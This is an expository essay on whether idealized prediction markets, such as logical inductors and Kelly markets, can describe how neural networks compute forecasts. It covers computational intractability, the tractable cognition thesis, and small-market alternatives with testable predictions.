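A forward pass is the calculation that turns a network's input into a forecast. For each token, it needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight used, plus extra work that grows with the length of the text. The version of Qwen3 that uses 3.3 billion weights per token therefore needs about 6.6 billion operations per token. The amount of work is known in advance, and the network does the calculation once rather than repeating it until its parts agree.

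A Kelly market with 1,000 traders and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would need about 300 million operations to combine the traders' forecasts, less than a twentieth of the operations in that forward pass. Making the forecasts would take additional computation.

As the number of questions grows, pricing combined bets directly soon takes more work than one forward pass. With 30 yes-or-no questions, it requires summing about 1.1 billion weights, which is still less work than a forward pass if each weight takes only one operation. With 33 questions, there are 8.6 billion weights, and the sum takes more work than a forward pass. With 100 questions, it would take as much work as about 2 × 10²⁰ forward passes.

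## What the cost means for describing real networks

A language model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning, because each new token requires another forward pass. But at 100 tokens a second, the Qwen3 model would need about 60 billion years to do as much work as directly pricing every combination of 100 yes-or-no questions. Faster methods exist for some sets of bets, but none can price every set exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. An idealized market therefore can't be the literal mechanism behind a network's forecasts.

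Supporters of the market model can respond that it might describe only what a network outputs, that it might be an ideal that networks approach, or that the market inside a network might be much smaller than the idealized one.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have had the same argument about human minds, because many of their theories assume that people perform NP-hard calculations. Iris van Rooij developed this objection into the tractable cognition thesis in 2008. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, which credits the thesis to Frixione and van Rooij, it holds that people have limited resources for thinking and can do only what those resources allow in a realistic time. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* applies the same constraint to artificial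 systems.

The thesis concerns the function that a theory attributes to a mind, the rule that pairs each input with an output. A theory can specify a function without explaining how the mind computes it. An idealized market, for example, pairs questions and evidence with prices. But as van Rooij, Wright and colleagues argue in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), some feasible method of computing the function must exist. If the function is NP-hard, no method can compute it in polynomial time for every input unless P = NP. This limit still applies if the brain or network computes the function implicitly, because it applies to every method.

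A more permissive version of the thesis allows functions that are hard to compute in general but easy when some feature of the input is small. For example, the running time might be 2ᵏ × n, where n is the number of events and k measures how tangled their connections are. With 100 events, this is 3,200 steps for k = 5 but about 10¹⁷ for k = 50. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several human abilities that fit this version but not the stricter one, though in one case of social reasoning, what people found difficult did not match what was hard to compute.

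### Why approximation is not enough

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that an intractable Bayesian model of the mind does not become tractable just because the mind only approximates it. This bears on the claim that a network only approximates the market. The paper's example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn and an empty driveway might consider whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on and whether the neighbors are away. The task is to find the combination of answers with the highest probability, given what the person has seen.

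This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold is NP-hard, however low the threshold. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that minds use approximate methods, and that these often run fast and perform well. They argue that this happens because the inputs in those cases are easy, and that approximation does not make every case easy.

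Approximating prices to within 0.25 is also NP-hard for a market that uses the softmax pricing rule and takes bets on three events at a time. Traders can bet so heavily on a list of conditions that the outcomes satisfying all of them, if there are any, carry at least eight ninths of the total weight. A program that could estimate any price to within 0.25 could then find one of those outcomes by going through the events in turn, betting heavily on the likelier side of each before pricing the next. This would solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

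Sampling can sometimes avoid the difficulty. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a program can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities it can't calculate efficiently. With 10,000 samples, the observed frequency of an event that happens half the time is typically within about 0.005 of its probability. But sampling doesn't help in the three-event market, because most samples would satisfy every condition on the list, so a fast sampler would solve 3-SAT.

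An approximation without an error bound also makes a theory hard to test. Suppose the idealized market's price for rain is 0.70 and the network's forecast is 0.55. This forecast contradicts the theory that the network computes the market price. If the theory is instead that the network uses some shortcut, someone has to specify the shortcut, since that is what describes the network. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable theory can be a useful working hypothesis in the meantime.

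### Doing the work during training

Training uses an enormous amount of computation, but it can't do all of the market's computation in advance if the function is hard. Training might find a procedure for calculating the prices, but the network would still have to run that procedure for each new question, and the procedure couldn't be fast for every input. Training might instead store the answers, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens, far too many for any network to store an answer to each.

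A further problem is how training would find a good procedure. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined three theories in which evolution equips the mind with efficient methods of thinking. They concluded that the theories only move the difficulty from thinking to evolution, which then has to solve a hard search problem. Gradient descent faces a similar problem. It finds networks that forecast well, but this doesn't show that it can find the prices of an idealized market.

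### A market that describes only the outputs

Defenders of intractable theories often say that people behave only "as if" they did the calculations. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare the mind to a bird's wing, which fits the results of aerodynamic calculations that the bird never does. A network might similarly produce market prices without containing a market.

Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* supports this reading. It proves that any prices a set of traders cannot exploit are also the prices of some market in which those traders take part.

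The proof starts with one trader, T, who wants to hold T(P) contracts when the prices are P. Wentworth adds a second trader, M, who takes the other side:

M(P) = −T(P).

Their holdings sum to zero, so the market is in equilibrium at the given prices. This would be true at any prices, but M also needs enough money to keep trading. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" has been proven and T buys one contract on it every day. If the price stays at 0.50, M loses 0.50 dollars a day, and a budget of 100 dollars lasts 200 days. If the price is instead 0.50 on the first day, 0.75 on the second, 0.875 on the third and so on, M's total losses are 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which never exceeds 1 dollar, so M can trade forever with a budget of 1 dollar.

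The same reasoning applies in general. T's budget limits its losses, and if T can't exploit the prices, its gains are limited too. M's losses equal T's gains, so M never runs out of money if its budget is large enough. With many traders, M takes the opposite side of their combined position, and the argument still works for infinitely many traders if their budgets add up to a finite amount. The prices of any logical inductor are therefore the prices of some market that contains every polynomial-time trader.

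The theorem is true of the prices whatever process produced them, so it gives no information about that process. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* notes that a system can be a logical inductor without simulating a market. M does not explain the prices either. If M's orders cancel T's at every possible price, their trading doesn't determine which price occurs. If M instead places a fixed order that cancels T's at the observed price, whoever designs M must already know that price.

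A commenter on *Why Subagents?* raised a similar worry about Wentworth's earlier argument. The commenter wrote that if a theorem lets us describe almost anything as having a utility function, calling something a utility maximizer may not tell us much. The commenter had understood theories of subagents to say something more substantial about the mind than that its preferences are incomplete and contain no cycles.

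The reply was that a lack of cycles is already a strong constraint, because most possible patterns of choice contain some, and that minds built from subagents should be easier for evolution to improve. Most small changes to such a mind produce another arrangement of subagents, which still avoids wasteful cycles, while a small change to another design would usually introduce waste. This is a conjecture about evolution and preferences. Extending it to networks that forecast would require showing that small changes to the weights do less harm in a network with a market inside than in one without.

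Finished networks also seem to fail the requirement of inexploitability. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model gave the same inconsistent answers almost every time. If a trader can profit from the same error forever, M eventually runs out of money whatever its budget, so the theorem does not apply. The as-if reading could still hold for a restricted range of questions. Van Rooij and colleagues accept as-if descriptions of this kind, in which a mind computes an easier function that matches the ideal one on the inputs it normally encounters.

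### A market as the limit of learning

Perhaps networks only approximate idealized markets, and do so more closely as they learn. But the theory of logical induction provides almost no guidance on how close a system should be at any particular time. A logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices on a finite number of days with nonsense, because traders can gain only a finite amount during those days. No finite record of forecasts could therefore show that a system is not a logical inductor.

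It is also impossible to calculate a general deadline by which a logical inductor's prices must be accurate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks, and suggests improving this.

A testable version of the theory needs a measure of error that researchers can calculate. The profit available to a specified group of traders is more practical than the distance from the idealized market's price, which nobody can calculate. For instance, the theory could predict that no program from a published list can gain more than 20 dollars over 10,000 questions while risking at most 1 dollar.

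The theory could also predict how fast the error shrinks. Suppose traders can guarantee a profit of 0.08 dollars per contract against a small language model, and the theory predicts that this profit halves each time training computation increases tenfold. The profit should then be 0.04 dollars against a model trained with ten times as much computation, and 0.02 dollars against one trained with a hundred times as much. Measured profits of 0.075 and 0.07 dollars would contradict the prediction. The guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar measured could serve as the error, but their 15 models differ in many ways besides training computation, so their results don't establish a rate.

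Even a confirmed rate would be evidence only about outputs. Any system, including a single Bayesian reasoner, becomes harder to exploit as its forecasts become more accurate and consistent.

### Markets with few traders

If the market is small enough to run inside a network, the model can describe an actual mechanism. A Kelly market with a fixed pool of traders needs little enough computation for this, but its guarantees cover only the strategies in the pool.

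*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a market of this kind for making decisions. Its agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It consults a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a specific reward.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
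2. The highest bidder wins, and the agent follows its recommendation and adopts its bid as an estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis under consideration also receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.9 but earns only 0.4, and another promises 0.6 and earns 0.6. Each starts with a wealth of 2, and the allowances are too small to matter. The first wins three auctions and loses 0.5 each time, which leaves it with 0.5. It can then bid no more than 0.5, so the second hypothesis wins. The allowance ensures that hypotheses that have lost their money eventually get another chance.

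Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have tested it repeatedly and found that the rewards fall short of the hypothesis's predictions by a total that grows without limit.

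The first condition comes with a bound that applies at any time. Wealth enters the market only through rewards and allowances, and no hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in each round n after round i. These allowances add up to about 14 over 10,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by an average of at most about 0.0014 per round.

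The second condition can take far longer to have any effect. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always promises and earns 0.5, while the tenth would earn 0.9. The tenth needs more than 0.5 to win an auction, and it would take about 5 × 10²² rounds to accumulate that much from this allowance.

A pool of ten hypotheses doesn't need such unequal allowances. If each receives 1/n in round n, the tenth can afford to bid 0.9 after a single round. This loosens the bound on overestimates to about 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. A small market can therefore learn at a realistic speed, but only from the hypotheses it includes.

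The agent also has to do slightly more computation than its hypotheses are allowed. If a hypothesis could use as much computation as the agent, it could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take the recommended action, so it would never test the hypothesis. A network's forward pass would similarly have to use more computation than any of the subpredictors it runs.

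### Which guarantees survive

Oesterheld and colleagues prove their main guarantees for agents that consider every hypothesis within a time limit, but the proofs need only a few hypotheses. If an option always yields at least a certain reward, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run, provided the pool contains a hypothesis that recommends the option and predicts that reward. If the agent can walk away from a Dutch book, such a hypothesis for walking away keeps it from losing money indefinitely. The long-run guarantee also applies to the average reward of an option whose results look random to the agent.

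For example, suppose the agent can take a fixed payment or bet on a distant binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and the agent can't predict these digits any better than coin flips. The fixed payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If the only hypothesis in the pool recommends the fixed payment, the agent earns 0.5 on average. If the pool also contains a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49, the agent is guaranteed at least 0.49 when the payment is 0.3 and gets 0.7 in the other rounds, for an average of about 0.6. The theory doesn't ensure that a small pool will contain the second hypothesis.

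A logical inductor's prices for related statements also become consistent in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they can strengthen their conditions to get a similar result. Their agent estimates only the reward for the option it chooses, so it doesn't assign probabilities to all the other events. One could use it as a forecaster by treating each possible forecast as an option and its accuracy score as the reward, but forecasts of different events could still contradict each other.

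If a network resembles a small market, we can predict where it should fail. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal that chooses a route between feeding sites. The general problem is intractable, but a theory that the animal can handle at most five sites is tractable and predicts that performance will break down with six or more. A market whose traders each bet on neighboring events would similarly have trouble with questions about more densely connected events. Researchers could ask a network about 30 events connected in a row, then about 30 equally familiar events with many more connections. The market theory predicts more contradictions among its answers about the second set, even if the network forecasts the individual events equally well.

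This result would be evidence that the network's computation is limited, but it would not show that the computation is a market. To show that, researchers would still have to find traders and their budgets inside the network.

### The same objection to Bayesian models

The argument about computation applies equally to the main alternative, that a network is a single Bayesian reasoner. Finding the most probable explanation is a Bayesian problem, and van Rooij and colleagues cite proofs that calculating probabilities in Bayesian models, exactly or approximately, is NP-hard in general. Oesterheld and colleagues say that Bayesian updating is feasible only when the environment is small or highly structured.

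Supporters of Bayesian theories have also tried to solve the problem by proposing a mechanism. In predictive coding, a theory of the brain, each level of processing predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only the errors. According to the philosopher Andy Clark, a major virtue of this theory is that it makes Bayesian reasoning tractable. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) question that claim in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*. A mechanism can make a hard function feasible to compute only if some property of the inputs makes the function easy.

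The same restrictions make both models easier to compute. Kwisthout and colleagues note that the most probable explanation can be found efficiently when the events form a network of small width. Width measures how tangled a network is, and it also determines how quickly some games can be solved. Bets on neighboring events are easy to price for a similar reason. With a fixed pool of forecasters, a Kelly market and a Bayesian average do the same calculation, so they require the same amount of computation.

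The idealized versions do differ in whether they are computable. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* distinguishes problems that a method can solve in principle from those it can solve in practice. A computer could calculate a logical inductor's prices in principle, but no computer can run a Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does. The comparison is uneven, though, because the definition of a logical inductor limits its traders to polynomial time, and a Bayesian reasoner with a similar time limit on its hypotheses is also computable.
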